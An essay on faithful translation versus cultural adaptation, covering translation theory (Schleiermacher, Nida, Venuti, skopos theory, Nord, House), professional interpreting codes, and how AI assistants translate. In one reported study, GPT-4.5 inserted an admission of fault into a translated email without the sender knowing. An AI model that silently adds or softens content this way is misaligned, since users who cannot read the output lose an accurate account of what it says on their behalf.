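# Faithful translation and cultural adaptation by AI systems

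## What can change when a text is translated?

Translation turns a text in one language (the source text) into an equivalent text in another (the target text). Software, including general AI assistants, now does much of this work. People ask these assistants to translate emails, contracts and jokes, and often cannot read the result.

Equivalence is hard to define because a translation can match its source in some ways and not others. It can state the same facts but sound ruder, or keep both the facts and the level of politeness but mention a holiday that means nothing to the new reader. Translators fix such mismatches by adaptation, which means deliberately changing references, tone or content to suit readers in another culture. People have long disagreed about how far translators should go, and the same question now applies to AI assistants.

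### Translation, localization and transcreation

Localization covers more than language. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, treats it as fitting a product or document to everything a particular market requires. Its *Localization vs. Internationalization* lists things that may need to change, including date and number formats, currency, keyboards, sorting order, colours and icons, images that might offend, and content subject to legal requirements. An accounting program may even need different logic if businesses in the new market keep their books differently.

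Transcreation departs furthest from the source's wording. Benetello (2018), in *When translation is not enough*, defines it as writing advertising copy from copy in another language, "as if the target text had originated in the target language and culture". The German slogan for Haribo sweets means that Haribo makes children happy and adults too. The Italian slogan means that Haribo is a delicacy to savour at any age, and the French one means that life is beautiful for grown-ups and children. All three can be sung to the jingle, which mattered more to the company than keeping the literal meaning.

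Benetello, who writes such copy for a living, checked well-known advertisements against the error sheet that reviewers at a large translation company use. Omissions and additions, for which a translator would lose marks, turned out to be normal practice. Control comes instead from a creative brief, which sets out the message, tone and audience, and from the client, who often picks from several versions.

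Scholars do not agree on where transcreation begins. Díaz-Millón and Olvera-Lobo (2021), in *Towards a definition of transcreation*, reviewed 64 academic works and found no common definition. Some scholars regard the term as a new label for translation. Others use it for reworking health education materials so that a particular language or ethnic group will understand them and find them relevant. A translator therefore cannot tell from the label alone how much freedom the client is granting. The freedom used to adapt Haribo's slogan would be inappropriate for the dosage in a leaflet.

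### Three layers of a text

Distinguishing a text's content, tone and references clears up much of the confusion about what a translation has changed. The content is the facts, judgements and requests in the text. The tone is how the writer expresses them, including register, formality and politeness. The references are things outside the text that the writer expects readers to recognize, such as a dish, a holiday or a sport.

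Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, give Chinese examples that fit each layer. In the example for content, a man walks ten *li*, or five kilometres. "He walked about five kilometers" keeps the content in a new unit, while "He ran ten miles" changes his pace and the distance. For tone, they use a sarcastic question, literally "Do I have to give you an award?", and prefer "What do you want, a medal?" because it serves the same purpose in an English conversation. In the example for reference, a woman plays the pipa, a Chinese lute, and a bad translation changes the instrument to a banjo.

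W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a vocabulary for grading translations in professional quality control, makes a similar division, with separate headings for accuracy, style (which includes register) and "locale appropriateness" (which includes culture-specific references).

Tone and content cannot always be separated. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes a manager asking whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American who cannot finish might answer "No". A Japanese colleague might signal the same hesitation with a phrase that means "It is possible". A literal English translation preserves the words but turns a probable no into a yes. Because the tone carries the content here, a translator who refuses to adapt the tone will distort the answer.

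### Culture-specific items

A culture-specific item, such as *pipa*, is a word or reference with no ready counterpart in the other culture. *Translating culture* (2012) describes such words as so deeply rooted in their own culture that they have no equivalent elsewhere.

In *How is Culture Rendered in Subtitles?*, Pedersen (2005) catalogued how subtitlers handle cultural references, using English-language films and television programmes and their Scandinavian subtitles. These are the options, slightly simplified.

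- Keep the item as it stands. This was by far the most common choice in Pedersen's material, though it gives no help to viewers who do not know the name.
- Keep it and explain it. Swedish subtitles for *The Office* turn "Ian Botham" into "the cricket player Ian Botham". The explanation takes up space, and some viewers may find it patronizing.
- Generalize. "The Corinth coffee shop" becomes "a café".
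- Substitute. In *The Last Boy Scout* a man's car has just blown up, his wife asks who did it, and he suggests Mr Rogers, the gentle host of an American children's programme. The Danish subtitles have Donald Duck.
- Delete it.

Substitution can create what Pedersen calls a credibility gap. In the comedy *Spy Hard*, an American agent mentions having gone to New York University, and the Danish subtitler changes this to the University of Copenhagen to preserve a joke that depends on abbreviations. Pedersen thinks this can work in comedy but hardly in a text whose main purpose is to inform.

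A translator can also replace a name with the information it conveys. When an English programme mentions the VE Day celebrations, the Danish subtitles give the date, 8 May 1945, and the Swedish ones refer to celebrations of the capitulation in the Second World War. Pedersen links the difference to the two audiences, since Denmark took part in the war and Sweden did not.

Pedersen leaves idioms out of his scheme, but translators have much the same options with them. For example, Yuan and colleagues prefer to translate the Chinese saying "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives" as "speak of the devil" rather than word for word. Cao Cao was a warlord of the second and third centuries.

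### One email, five versions

Suppose an American manager writes to a colleague in Japan: "I was disappointed by last week's draft. Let's knock this out of the park before Thanksgiving." The email contains a criticism, a baseball idiom for doing something brilliantly, and a deadline tied to an American holiday, which falls on 26 November in 2026. The table gives English glosses of five possible Japanese versions.

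| Version | Gloss of the Japanese text | Layer touched | Has the message changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | "I was disappointed by last week's draft. Let's hit this out of the park before Thanksgiving." | None | Not on paper, but the colleague may not know the date and may find the first sentence harsher than the manager meant it |
| Explained | "I was disappointed by last week's draft. Let's hit this out of the park (do it brilliantly) before Thanksgiving (26 November)." | References, by addition | No |
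| Replaced | "I was disappointed by last week's draft. Let's do a brilliant job on this before 26 November." | References | No, though the American colour has gone |
| Softened | "Thank you for last week's draft. There may be a few places we could still improve. Let's do a brilliant job on this before 26 November." | References and tone, and perhaps content | Only if the colleague fails to infer the disappointment |
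| Criticism dropped | "Let's do a brilliant job on this before 26 November." | References and content | Yes |

A workable test is whether the colleague would know, after reading the translation, what the manager thought of the draft, what the manager wants now, and by when. The replaced version passes because it uses the date. A translator who looked for a Japanese holiday instead might be tempted by the similar name of Labour Thanksgiving Day, but that falls on 23 November and would make the deadline three days earlier. Generalizing to "the late-November holiday" is no safer, since a reader in Japan would probably think of the same day.

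The softened version is much harder to judge. Tenzer and colleagues summarize earlier research as showing that American business writing favours direct and explicit statements, while Japanese business writing relies more on hierarchy, politeness and indirect expression. Americans can overlook indirect criticism from Japanese colleagues, who may in turn find Americans too blunt. If so, the literal version can convey more displeasure than the manager felt. A Japanese reader might also easily recognise the disappointment behind "a few places we could still improve". But a colleague who has worked with Americans for years may expect them to be blunt, take the mild wording at face value and conclude that the draft was nearly fine.

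Softening can also add content. Tenzer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate workplace emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor. In one email, the employee asks for two more days to finish a report because a data dashboard run by another colleague is out of date. When the prompt included an explanation of Japanese business etiquette, the translation contained the phrase "my failure to check properly". In the English email, the employee apologizes for the inconvenience but does not admit to any such failure. The phrase is a conventional way to soften a request in Japanese, but it is also a written admission of fault, and an employee who reads no Japanese would not know it was there.

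### Whose interests count

The source text's author, the user who asks for the translation, and the reader all have a stake in these choices. Nord (2007) makes the same division in *Function plus Loyalty*, a work on professional ethics, with the "client or commissioner" in place of the user. Nord points out that the three may expect different things of a translator, so it can be impossible to satisfy them all.

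One person can fill two of the roles. If the manager pastes the email into an assistant, the manager is both author and user, and may well welcome some help with tact. If the manager sends the email in English and the colleague in Japan asks an assistant to translate it, the user is the reader, who has good reason to want to know exactly how unhappy the manager is. The softened version could serve the manager well in the first case and mislead the colleague in the second. When a head office orders a translation of the manager's message for staff in Osaka, the author, user and reader are all different people. The office might prefer a calm message to an accurate one, even if that is worse for both the manager and the staff.

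### Adaptation, error and unrequested change

An adaptation is a deliberate change, while an error is a failure such as a misread word or a lost sentence. *From Words to Worlds* (2026), a study of machine translation and culture, makes a similar distinction when it sorts errors in culture-loaded phrases into seven types. A "sense error" comes from misinterpretation, as opposed to deliberate cultural substitution. Another type is "mis-substitution", where the translator picks a misleading counterpart from the target culture. Labour Thanksgiving Day would be a fair example, and it shows that an attempt at adaptation can itself end in error.

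Nobody can directly observe the intention behind a change made by translation software, so a checker has to judge from the change itself. Translating "Thanksgiving" as "26 November" looks like a choice made for a foreign reader, while translating it as "Christmas" looks like a mistake.

An unrequested change is an adaptation or error in meaning, tone or reference that the user neither asked for nor was told about. If the manager types only "translate this into Japanese", softening the criticism without comment is an unrequested adaptation, and giving the deadline as 26 October is an unrequested error. If the manager asks for wording that suits a Japanese office, the same softening is a requested adaptation, at least until it hides the criticism altogether.

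W3C defines accuracy more strictly, as "nothing added, deleted, or changed" relative to the meaning of the source, apart from differences that the translation specifications (the written requirements for the job) authorize. Under that definition, unauthorized softening is an error, however tactful. Separate names for different kinds of error are still useful because the remedies differ. Better knowledge of American holidays will stop a model from confusing Thanksgiving with Christmas, but better knowledge of Japanese manners might well lead it to soften more.

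Translators can also disclose what they changed. In an earlier article, Nord argues that translators who depart from the conventions their users expect must tell them what they are doing and why, because otherwise they deceive them. In a German New Testament that she produced with the biblical scholar Klaus Berger, one verse speaks of God's "[new] creation", with square brackets to show that they added "new" for modern readers. An assistant can similarly add a line under the translation saying that it replaced the holiday with a date.

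### Dedicated systems and general models

Developers build dedicated translation systems, such as Meta's NLLB-200, for one task and train them largely on sentences paired with their translations. In the classic design, the user supplies a text, picks two languages, and can enter nothing else. Developers train general language models, the kind behind chat assistants, on many kinds of text and then train them further to follow written instructions. Translation is one of many tasks a user can request from these models.

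Yuan and colleagues tested dedicated translation systems and general models on passages from novels, with another AI model grading the results out of seven. NLLB-200, a dedicated system, averaged 3.10, and GPT-4, a general model, averaged 5.14. The two categories overlap, though. Seed-X, which they class as a dedicated system, is a language model specialized for translation, and its score of 4.76 is almost the same as that of a general model ten times its size.

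For adaptation, the important difference is that a general model can take instructions. Human translators work from a translation brief, the client's statement of whom the translation is for and what it should do. In *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, Nord (2005) says translators should use the brief to decide whether and how the source text's purposes can work for the new audience. A user can give a general model the same information, and the model can act on it because the request and the source text both arrive in the prompt as ordinary language.

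Tenzer and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 three prompts of increasing length. Asked only to translate the email into Japanese, the model kept the American first names and added a polite suffix, *-san* or *-sama*. When told that a subordinate in the United States was writing to a Japanese supervisor, it switched to surnames. The third prompt set out Japanese business etiquette, and the model used job titles and signed with the sender's full name. The first prompt contained nothing about forms of address, but a Japanese email needs one, so the model had to choose without knowing who would read it.

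## What have translation theorists argued about fidelity and adaptation?

Translation theorists disagree about whether the translator or the reader should bridge the gap between two cultures. Paul's instruction in his letter to the Romans to greet one another with a holy kiss illustrates most of their positions. Kissing was a customary greeting in New Testament times, but many later congregations would find the instruction strange. A translator can keep the kiss, explain it, or replace it with a local greeting.

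### Schleiermacher's two paths

Schleiermacher, a German theologian and translator of Plato, gave the lecture *On the Different Methods of Translating* at the Royal Academy of Sciences in Berlin on 24 June 1813. He argued that translators have only two paths. They can leave the author alone as far as possible and move the reader towards the author, or they can leave the reader alone and move the author towards the reader, so that a Roman writes as he would have if he had been a German addressing Germans. Schleiermacher thought translators had to keep to one path, because if they mixed the two, author and reader would probably never meet.

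Schleiermacher preferred to move the reader toward the author because he believed that people think in and through the language they grow up with. If so, a translator cannot separate Tacitus's thought from his Latin and restate it in German. To know what a German Tacitus would have written, the translator would have to replace everything the historian had said and heard in Latin since childhood with a German upbringing. Schleiermacher called this goal both unattainable and "futile and empty in itself".

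Schleiermacher used comedy as an example. Comic dialogue depends on the manners of its own time and place, so a translator who makes a foreign playwright talk like a native often encounters things the native audience has no words for. The translator must then cut them, which damages the play, or invent replacements. Schleiermacher complained that the resulting mixture throws the reader back and forth like a ball between two worlds. The Danish subtitles that send an American agent to the University of Copenhagen are a modern example of this problem.

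Schleiermacher acknowledged the drawbacks of his own method. The translator tries to give readers the impression that the original makes on an educated amateur, who enjoys reading the foreign language but never forgets that it is foreign. To do this, the translator has to bend German towards Latin or Greek and write less gracefully than he could, so readers may mistake his skilful work for a schoolboy's. The method also requires a flexible language and a public that already knows and wants foreign works. Schleiermacher recommended starting with free imitations and paraphrases if the public was not ready.

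All of this applied only to scholarship and the arts. He classed commercial translation, even in writing, as "interpreting", which he treated as a different activity. Citing him in favour of translating a business letter word for word extends his argument beyond what he meant it to cover.

In *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*, Pym (1995) objects to Schleiermacher's strict choice between two kinds of translation. Schleiermacher's lecture lists no features that would mark a text as one kind or the other, and it doesn't refer to any actual translation. Pym also argues that the picture of two separate sides leaves out the translator, a living person who may belong partly to both. He connects the sharpness of the choice to its historical moment, when Berlin was debating what sort of peace to seek with Napoleon and Germans associated the method Schleiermacher disliked with the French.

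The politics may explain Schleiermacher's tone, but they don't refute his argument about language and thought. His rule against mixing the two methods is much weaker, since subtitlers keep one name and replace another within the same film, and viewers can mostly follow the result.

A second objection comes from the American translator and theorist Lawrence Venuti, who adopted much of Schleiermacher's preference but is also one of his sharper critics. In *Genealogies of Translation Theory*, he points out that the "amateur" whose impression the translator must reproduce belonged to a small educated class. A man who came to Leipzig as a bookseller's apprentice in 1805 recalled that even Schiller and Goethe sold poorly. Most middle-class readers preferred Gothic tales, romances and travel books. On Venuti's reading, Schleiermacher wanted translation to help an educated minority shape the German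 language and, through it, a national culture.

### Nida and equivalent effect

Eugene Nida, an American linguist and Baptist minister who specialized in Bible translation, started from the reader's response. His *Principles of Correspondence* (1964) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. In formal equivalence, the translator matches the form and content of the source text as closely as possible, poetry for poetry and sentence for sentence, and judges accuracy by constant comparison with the source. In dynamic equivalence, the translator aims for the new readers to have substantially the same relationship to the message as the first readers did.

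A translator of Romans who aims for formal equivalence keeps the "holy kiss" and probably adds a footnote about ancient greetings. Nida's example of dynamic equivalence is J. B. Phillips's English version, which has "give one another a hearty handshake all around". In one of his more modest examples, "white as snow" can become "white as egret feathers" for people who have never seen snow, if that is how they describe anything very white.

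Nida argued for going this far because some translators want to affect what people do. A missionary wants readers to find a passage meaningful for their own lives as well as understand it. But Nida thought dynamic equivalence suited only some translations, depending on the message, the purposes of the author and translator, and the audience. Students of medieval French literature who read no French, for example, need a close rendering with plenty of footnotes. He also recognized many grades between the two poles.

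Schleiermacher had already described something very like dynamic equivalence, which he called imitation, and rejected it. The imitator wants the new work to affect its readers as the original affected its own, and gives up "the identity of the work" to achieve this. Phillips's handshake is an example. His readers learn that early Christians greeted each other warmly, but will picture them shaking hands. They lose the word "holy", for which "hearty" is no substitute. It is also hard to know what effect to reproduce, since a translator can only guess how the sentence struck its first hearers in Rome.

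The translator Susan Bernofsky defended Nida in *Farewell, Dynamic Equivalencer* (2011), published on Translationista after his death. She counts herself a follower of Schleiermacher and Venuti, and the handshake that replaced the holy kiss made her think of Connecticut in the 1960s. But when she heard Venuti argue in a lecture that the flawed example invalidated Nida's principle, she thought this was a fallacy. Modern readers do not know what to make of a holy kiss, so a translator has to do something about it. Bernofsky wants a version that conveys both what the kiss was for and the world in which people greeted each other that way, and she sees no need to choose between Nida and Venuti.

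She is right about the logic, but the examples differ. The snow only shows how white something is, so replacing it with egret feathers loses very little. The kiss is both a greeting and a fact about the people in the letter, so a translator who replaces it changes what the reader learns about them.

### Venuti's case against fluency

In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Venuti argues against the idea that a translation should read as though nobody had translated it.

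1. English-language publishers, reviewers and readers reward fluency. Venuti quotes reviews from 1947 to 2005 that repeatedly praise translations for sounding natural, which in practice means current standard English without archaisms, dialect or slang.
2. Fluency hides the translator. Readers see no trace of anyone's choices and take the translation for the original, though it is only one person's reading of it.
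3. To make a foreign text this smooth, the translator has to fit it to the language and values that already dominate the target culture. Publishers also tend to pass over foreign books that will not fit.
4. English-speaking readers therefore meet other cultures mainly in a form that confirms their own, and less prestigious varieties of English disappear from translated books.

In *Visibility (and invisibility)*, Emmerich distinguishes three things that Venuti calls invisible: the translator as co-producer of the text, the translator's activity within a fluent text, and translation as a cultural practice, which is invisible because publishers bring so little foreign literature into English.

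Venuti calls the fluent approach domestication, translating so that a text reads as if it had been written in the reader's own culture. His remedy is foreignization, translating so that readers can tell the text comes from another culture. For example, a standard English version of Schleiermacher's lecture has the phrase "bent toward a foreign likeness". Venuti suggests "toward a foreign likeness bent", which follows the German word order and sounds archaic in English.

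That phrase is strange entirely because of how it uses English. For Venuti, translators construct the foreign by disrupting the habits of the receiving language, so the result depends on those habits. They can do this with archaism, dialect or a mixture of styles, or by choosing a book that doesn't fit local taste. Foreignization therefore doesn't mean literal translation, though people often use the word that way.

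### Objections to foreignization

Critics have had trouble saying which translations count as foreignizing. *Foreignisation and resistance* (Myskja, 2013) reviews the dispute and reports the objections of Maria Tymoczko, who shares Venuti's concern with cultural power. She complains that he never gives necessary and sufficient criteria for foreignization. In her view, he treats it as a universal standard that a translation either meets or doesn't, without saying how much strangeness is enough.

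One of Venuti's own cases supports her argument. Freud used an everyday German word, *Fehlleistungen*, for slips of the tongue and similar mistakes, and the standard English edition translates it as "parapraxis". The term looks foreign, but Bruno Bettelheim objected that such choices made Freud sound like a medical scientist and so acceptable to English-speaking doctors, which in Venuti's terms is domestication. Venuti noticed that the same edition also uses homely phrases such as "names go out of my head", and he seems to regard the clash of styles as potentially foreignizing. Myskja adds that a consistently plain Freud might have jarred on the medical profession just as much. A critic could therefore argue that either version, mixed or plain, is domesticating or foreignizing.

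The political claim is also hard to sustain. Tymoczko argues that any translation procedure, including foreignization, can serve cultural colonization. Tarek Shamma tested the point on nineteenth-century translations from Arabic. Richard Burton's *Arabian Nights* follows Arabic phrasing closely enough to produce "despite the nose of thee", leaves words such as "Alhamdolillah" ("thank God") in Arabic, and uses a lot of archaic English. Burton also turned slaves into eunuchs whenever he could and added footnotes full of sex and violence. Shamma thinks readers were more likely to feel superior to Arabs than to doubt themselves. He considers Wilfrid Scawen Blunt's aims much more sympathetic. Yet Blunt gave his Arab characters the damsels and mail-coats of European chivalry, which Shamma counts as domestication.

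*The Danger of Foreignization*, a study of Ling Shuhua's English autobiographical book *Ancient Melodies*, similarly argues that foreignization can turn into exoticism under certain circumstances. It also lists an "elitist tendency" among the existing criticisms of Venuti.

Venuti replied to Shamma that Burton had told his readers that moral norms are relative and that the tales were no more indecent than Shakespeare or Swift. He adds that Burton sold the work by subscription at a high price, so its readers were probably sophisticated people who would enjoy an attack on British prudery. Myskja answers that footnotes about grotesque punishments can hardly have been aimed at prudery. Venuti also concedes a good deal to those who call the method elitist, since his defence relies on a small and wealthy readership to produce the right effect.

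Michael Cronin argues that foreignization is particularly unsuited to minority languages under threat from major ones. English can absorb some odd syntax without harm, but a language that is losing speakers to English, such as Irish, is already under constant pressure to imitate English phrasing. A translator who carries English phrasing into Irish adds to that pressure, and fluent Irish might be the better way to resist it.

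Venuti has revised or clarified his position several times. In later editions he denies that "domestication" and "foreignization" are neat opposites. He says they name ethical attitudes towards the foreign text and vary in meaning by culture and period, while "fluent" and "resistant" describe style. Elsewhere he has called the first two terms aids to research. In *The Scandals of Translation* (1998) he turned to "minoritizing" translation, which uses marginal forms of the target language to weaken the dominance of the main one. Pym, in *Venuti's scandals (review note)*, replies that the original distinction no longer applies, because domestication into a minority language is now acceptable. He adds that Venuti uses standard academic English to argue for non-standard language. A 2018 reissue of Venuti's earlier book has a new introduction that the publisher describes as a counterblast against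 "simplistic interpretations".

These replies make the theory more accurate but less useful to translators. If a translation is foreignizing only when it unsettles particular readers at a particular time, a translator cannot know while working on a sentence whether it will qualify. Myskja also warns that if critics define foreignization by its effect, the claim that foreignization produces that effect is circular. The second step of Venuti's argument, that readers of a fluent translation tend to forget they are reading someone's interpretation, still holds. But a preface or a few notes can remind them without making the English strange.

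### Purpose and loyalty

The German scholars Hans Vermeer and Katharina Reiss tried to avoid the choice between faithful and free translation. Vermeer published the first version of skopos theory, which he named after the Greek word for purpose, in 1978 and developed it further with Reiss in the 1980s. In this theory, the purpose of a translation determines the method. The source text is an "offer of information", and the translator makes a new offer to new readers.

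Three rules follow, in order of priority.

- The translation must serve its purpose.
- It must make sense to its readers in their own situation.
- It must stand in some recognizable relation to the source text. How close a relation depends on the purpose and on how the translator interprets the source.

Fidelity therefore comes last, and it can range from close imitation to loose resemblance. The translator learns the purpose from the client's translation brief. A full brief covers the readers, time, place, occasion and medium, as well as practical matters such as the deadline and fee. If the client doesn't supply one, perhaps through inexperience, the translator should help to work one out. A translator of Romans could rightly keep the kiss for historians and use the handshake for a youth group.

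An obvious worry about skopos theory is that it permits anything. In Pneuma Review's *The End of an Era?*, Jonathan Downie gives the example of a CV that lists the Sorbonne. A translator who changes this to "Oxford" has found a cultural equivalent, but the applicant will look like a liar if the employer checks. Similarly, a Bible translation would be false if it moved Jesus's birth to Boston because American readers know Boston better than Bethlehem. A translator strictly following the theory's three rules could object that "Oxford" fails to serve the applicant's purpose once somebody checks, but that objection treats the change only as a bad tactic, when the main problem is that it is false. Downie cites Pym's criticism that skopos theory lacked logical and ethical limits and made the translator a mere provider of services for other people's purposes.

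Christiane Nord, who works within the same tradition, accepted that there was a problem. In *Manipulation and Loyalty in Functional Translation*, she describes the charge that radical skopos theory lets the end justify the means, which would make it unsuitable for literary and biblical texts, where the author's personal intention matters greatly. She responds by adding loyalty, which is a responsibility towards people rather than a relation between two texts, as fidelity is. Downie explains loyalty as a commitment to the clients and authors translators work with, and to the culture they work in. A client's purpose still guides the translator, but only if it is compatible with what the author was trying to communicate.

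Nord says that loyalty can correct translation based on equivalence as well as translation based on purpose, so it limits literal translators too. If a Japanese colleague's polite refusal is translated into English as "It is possible", the translation is faithful to the words but disloyal to the colleague. Translators also owe loyalty to their readers. *Function + Loyalty*, on Bible translation, aims for a text that works for its audience without betraying their trust that they are reading God's word.

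The weakness of Nord's concept of loyalty is that it doesn't rank the people to whom a translator owes something, and Nord concedes that their expectations can be impossible to reconcile. Translators of Paul also can't ask him what he meant. Nord's practical solution is to disclose the translator's choices, as her own New Testament translation does by putting added words in square brackets. Disclosure does not settle who is right, but it lets readers see choices they might disagree with. Some professional codes of conduct turn duties of this kind into rules.

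### House's overt and covert translation

In the 1970s, as part of a method for judging the quality of translations, the German linguist Juliane House argued that the kind of translation needed depends on the text. Some texts, such as a wartime speech or a famous sermon, are closely tied to the culture and occasion that produced them. These call for overt translation, which is openly a translation and lets new readers look in on an event that was addressed to other people. Those readers cannot respond exactly as the first audience did, and the translator should not pretend they can.

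House recommends covert translation for texts that address readers in both the source and target cultures in much the same way, such as business letters, tourist brochures and instructions for a machine. A covert translation should work like an original in the target culture, and its readers need not notice that it is a translation.

In covert translation, the translator applies a "cultural filter", House's term for adjusting a text to the way people in the target culture usually communicate. Her comparisons of German and English suggest that German speakers tend to be more direct and explicit than English speakers, and to focus more on content than on the person addressed. A German instruction might therefore become a suggestion in English. The American manager's email about a disappointing draft is a good candidate for covert translation into Japanese, and the filter could justify softening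 it somewhat.

House argues that translators should base the cultural filter on research into how the two cultures differ, and that changes based on stereotypes are unjustified. This is a stricter test than Nida's equivalent effect or Vermeer's purpose, because outsiders can check the evidence. It is also hard to meet, because researchers have compared few pairs of languages as thoroughly as German and English, and averages are a poor guide to what one reader expects, such as a Japanese colleague who has worked with Americans for years.

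A text's classification can also be uncertain. Pym includes House's overt and covert in a long list of paired terms, alongside formal and dynamic, and complains that such pairs leave no place for the translator. House's pair at least applies to kinds of text, so a translator can use it before starting work. But many texts fit both categories. A company founder's speech to staff is both a historical event and a set of instructions, so the translator may have to treat different paragraphs differently.

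### The theories applied to the holy kiss

The table applies each theory to Paul's phrase for two groups of readers: students of early Christianity, and members of a modern congregation who would never greet each other with a kiss.

| Theory | For the students | For the congregation |
|---|---|---|
| Schleiermacher | Keep the kiss | Keep the kiss, and convey the ancient custom as briefly as possible |
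| Nida | Keep the kiss and add a footnote | Use a local greeting |
| Venuti | Keep the kiss, in English that reminds readers they are reading a translation | The same |
| Reiss and Vermeer | Keep the kiss, if the brief is to inform | Use a handshake if the brief is to guide behaviour, or the kiss if it is to report Paul's words |
| Nord | Keep the kiss | Use a handshake only if it respects Paul's intention and readers can learn of the change |
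| House | Keep the kiss, since the letter calls for overt translation | Keep the kiss in the letter, but change the greeting in a parish leaflet that welcomes visitors |

All the theorists would keep the kiss in a translation for the students, even Nida, who is the most open to the handshake. For the congregation, they disagree over whether the sentence is an instruction to the people now reading it or a record of what Paul told the Romans. A handshake may carry out the instruction better than a kiss that nobody will give, but it is false as a record. A Bible translator usually has to treat the sentence as both, which is probably why this verse has caused so much argument.

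Venuti's row is more complicated than it looks because, by his own account, strangeness depends on what readers are used to. English Bibles have used "holy kiss" for centuries, and the King James Version of 1611 reads "Salute one another with an holy kiss". Churchgoers who grew up with the phrase may find it less startling than "hearty handshake", so for them the most literal version may not foreignize anything.

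The theorists agree more about explaining the greeting to readers than about how to translate it. Schleiermacher wants the translator to make readers aware of the foreign world, Nida allows a footnote, and skopos theory requires a text that makes sense to its readers. Only Venuti has much reason to leave a congregation puzzled. A version such as "greet one another with a holy kiss, the usual greeting among believers" would suit most of the others, although Schleiermacher might call it a paraphrase and Nord would want the added words marked.

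## What may professional translators and interpreters change?

Professional rules allow very different amounts of adaptation for different purposes. A court interpreter must not convert a witness's kilos into pounds, but a team adapting a health questionnaire may change a mile to a kilometre, and an advertising copywriter may replace a slogan. The rules also differ on who can approve a change and how the people affected find out about it.

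### Court interpreters

The *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) covers both interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, and translators, who work with writing. Members may not "alter, add to, or omit anything from the content and intent" of a message. Interpreters must also preserve the speaker's emotions and "not soften or enhance the force of messages conveyed or language used". In court they also keep hesitations and incoherence, and they pass on an obvious untruth as the speaker told it. AUSIT began reviewing the code in August 2025 and has not given a date for the new version.

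American court rules are similar. TAJIT's *Code of Ethics*, for court interpreters in Texas, prohibits distortion "through addition, omission, explanation, or paraphrasing". Its wording on accuracy nearly matches that of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT). In a position paper, NAJIT (2016) tells interpreters not to summarize in legal settings, where professional standards almost always forbid it.

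The most practical guidance is in California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025), which takes interpreters through common difficulties.

- Register: if the speaker says "gentleman", do not turn it into "guy".
- Profanity: interpret it as profanity.
- Mistakes: if a judge or lawyer misspeaks, interpret the mistake.
- Idioms: use an equivalent idiom if the target language has one, and otherwise interpret literally.
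- Money and measurements: do not convert them.
- Culture-bound terms with no translation: leave them in the source language and spell them for the court reporter. The judge or a lawyer can ask for an explanation.

The rule on idioms shows that courts do not want word-for-word interpreting. A court interpreter could use "speak of the devil" for the Chinese saying about Cao Cao, but could not change ten *li* to "five kilometres", which Yuan and colleagues prefer in a novel.

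Literal interpreting can distort evidence. In NAJIT's *On Verbatim*, the court interpreter Ángeles Estrada describes a murder trial in which a witness said of the victim, "estaba agonizando". The interpreter on duty translated this as "she was agonizing", then consulted a colleague and corrected the record to "she was dying", which is all the Spanish means. The first version implied a tortured death, which might have made the crime seem more serious in law.

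Iowa's code for court interpreters requires the "closest natural equivalent" of the message (Iowa Legislature, 2024), the same phrase Nida used to define good translation. But the interpreters must work "without explanation", so they cannot say aloud what Nida would let a translator explain in a footnote.

Courts have good reason to be strict about register, because jurors judge a witness's manner as well as the facts. Susan Berk-Seligson tested this for *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990) by playing mock jurors the same Spanish testimony with different English interpretations. When the interpreter included polite forms such as "sir", the jurors found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. An interpreter who adds or drops polite forms can therefore help one side even while translating the facts accurately.

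Some courts let interpreters give explanations, but the judge controls them. Under the code that Fairfax County, Virginia, publishes, an interpreter who sees a misunderstanding that nobody else can clear up should ask the court's permission to explain. Nevada's courts can also make exceptions to their code in unusual situations if communication would otherwise fail (Nevada Courts, 2025).

An interpreter who needs to speak for herself in a California court must call herself "the interpreter", as in "May the interpreter request a clarification?" She says "I" only when interpreting a speaker who says "I". If she said "I don't understand" about herself, the court could mistake it for the witness's answer.

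### Medical interpreters

Rules for medical interpreters start from a similar idea of accuracy. In the United States, the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), require interpreters to repeat everything, even if it seems irrelevant or rude. Interpreters must not replace a doctor's medical terms with simpler explanations unless the patient's language has no equivalent, but they may ask the doctor to use plainer language.

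The main difference from court interpreters is that medical interpreters should alert everyone to a serious cultural misunderstanding. If a doctor tells a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to take a pill, the interpreter may point out the possible conflict. She doesn't need a judge's permission, but she must make clear that the words are her own. NCIHC's model request for clarification, which she addresses to all parties, begins "I, the interpreter, did not understand".

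NCIHC is revising its code, and the draft gives interpreters more to do. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* allows interpreters to share cultural information if it would prevent a misunderstanding and the participants are not explaining it themselves. For example, some patients avoid saying "no" directly, so a doctor may think they have agreed. The Japanese colleague's "It is possible" raises the same problem. A medical interpreter could translate the patient's answer as it stands and then add, speaking for herself, that it may not mean yes, so that the doctor can check with the patient.

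NCIHC also warns interpreters against stereotypes. Interpreters should treat what they know about a culture as a hypothesis about the individual patient and check it before acting on it. For instance, they could say that many speakers of a language have probably heard of a certain belief, but should not say that those speakers hold it.

This freedom mostly allows interpreters to add comments, not to change the message. There are small exceptions, such as replacing a gesture with one that means the same in the listener's culture. But the draft still requires interpreters to preserve the speaker's level of politeness and formality. In one of its scenarios, the interpreter conveys the tone of a surgeon who is brusque to the point of rudeness. An interpreter who silently softened the American manager's criticism of the draft report would break NCIHC's rules as well as AUSIT's.

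### Conduit or mediator?

The court rules come close to what scholars call the conduit model, in which the interpreter carries messages without affecting them. In the mediator model, the interpreter is a third participant who helps the other two understand each other, sometimes by explaining or asking questions.

Recordings of real encounters show that the conduit model describes interpreters' work poorly. For *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), Cecilia Wadensjö recorded Swedish–Russian conversations in settings such as police interviews and medical appointments. She found that interpreters coordinate a conversation as well as relay it, for example by asking for clarification and influencing whose turn it is to speak. The interpreters in Galina Bolden's 2000 study of doctors taking medical histories from Russian-speaking patients went further. They themselves questioned patients about medically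 relevant details, then reported the results to the doctor and left out much of what the patients had said about their own concerns.

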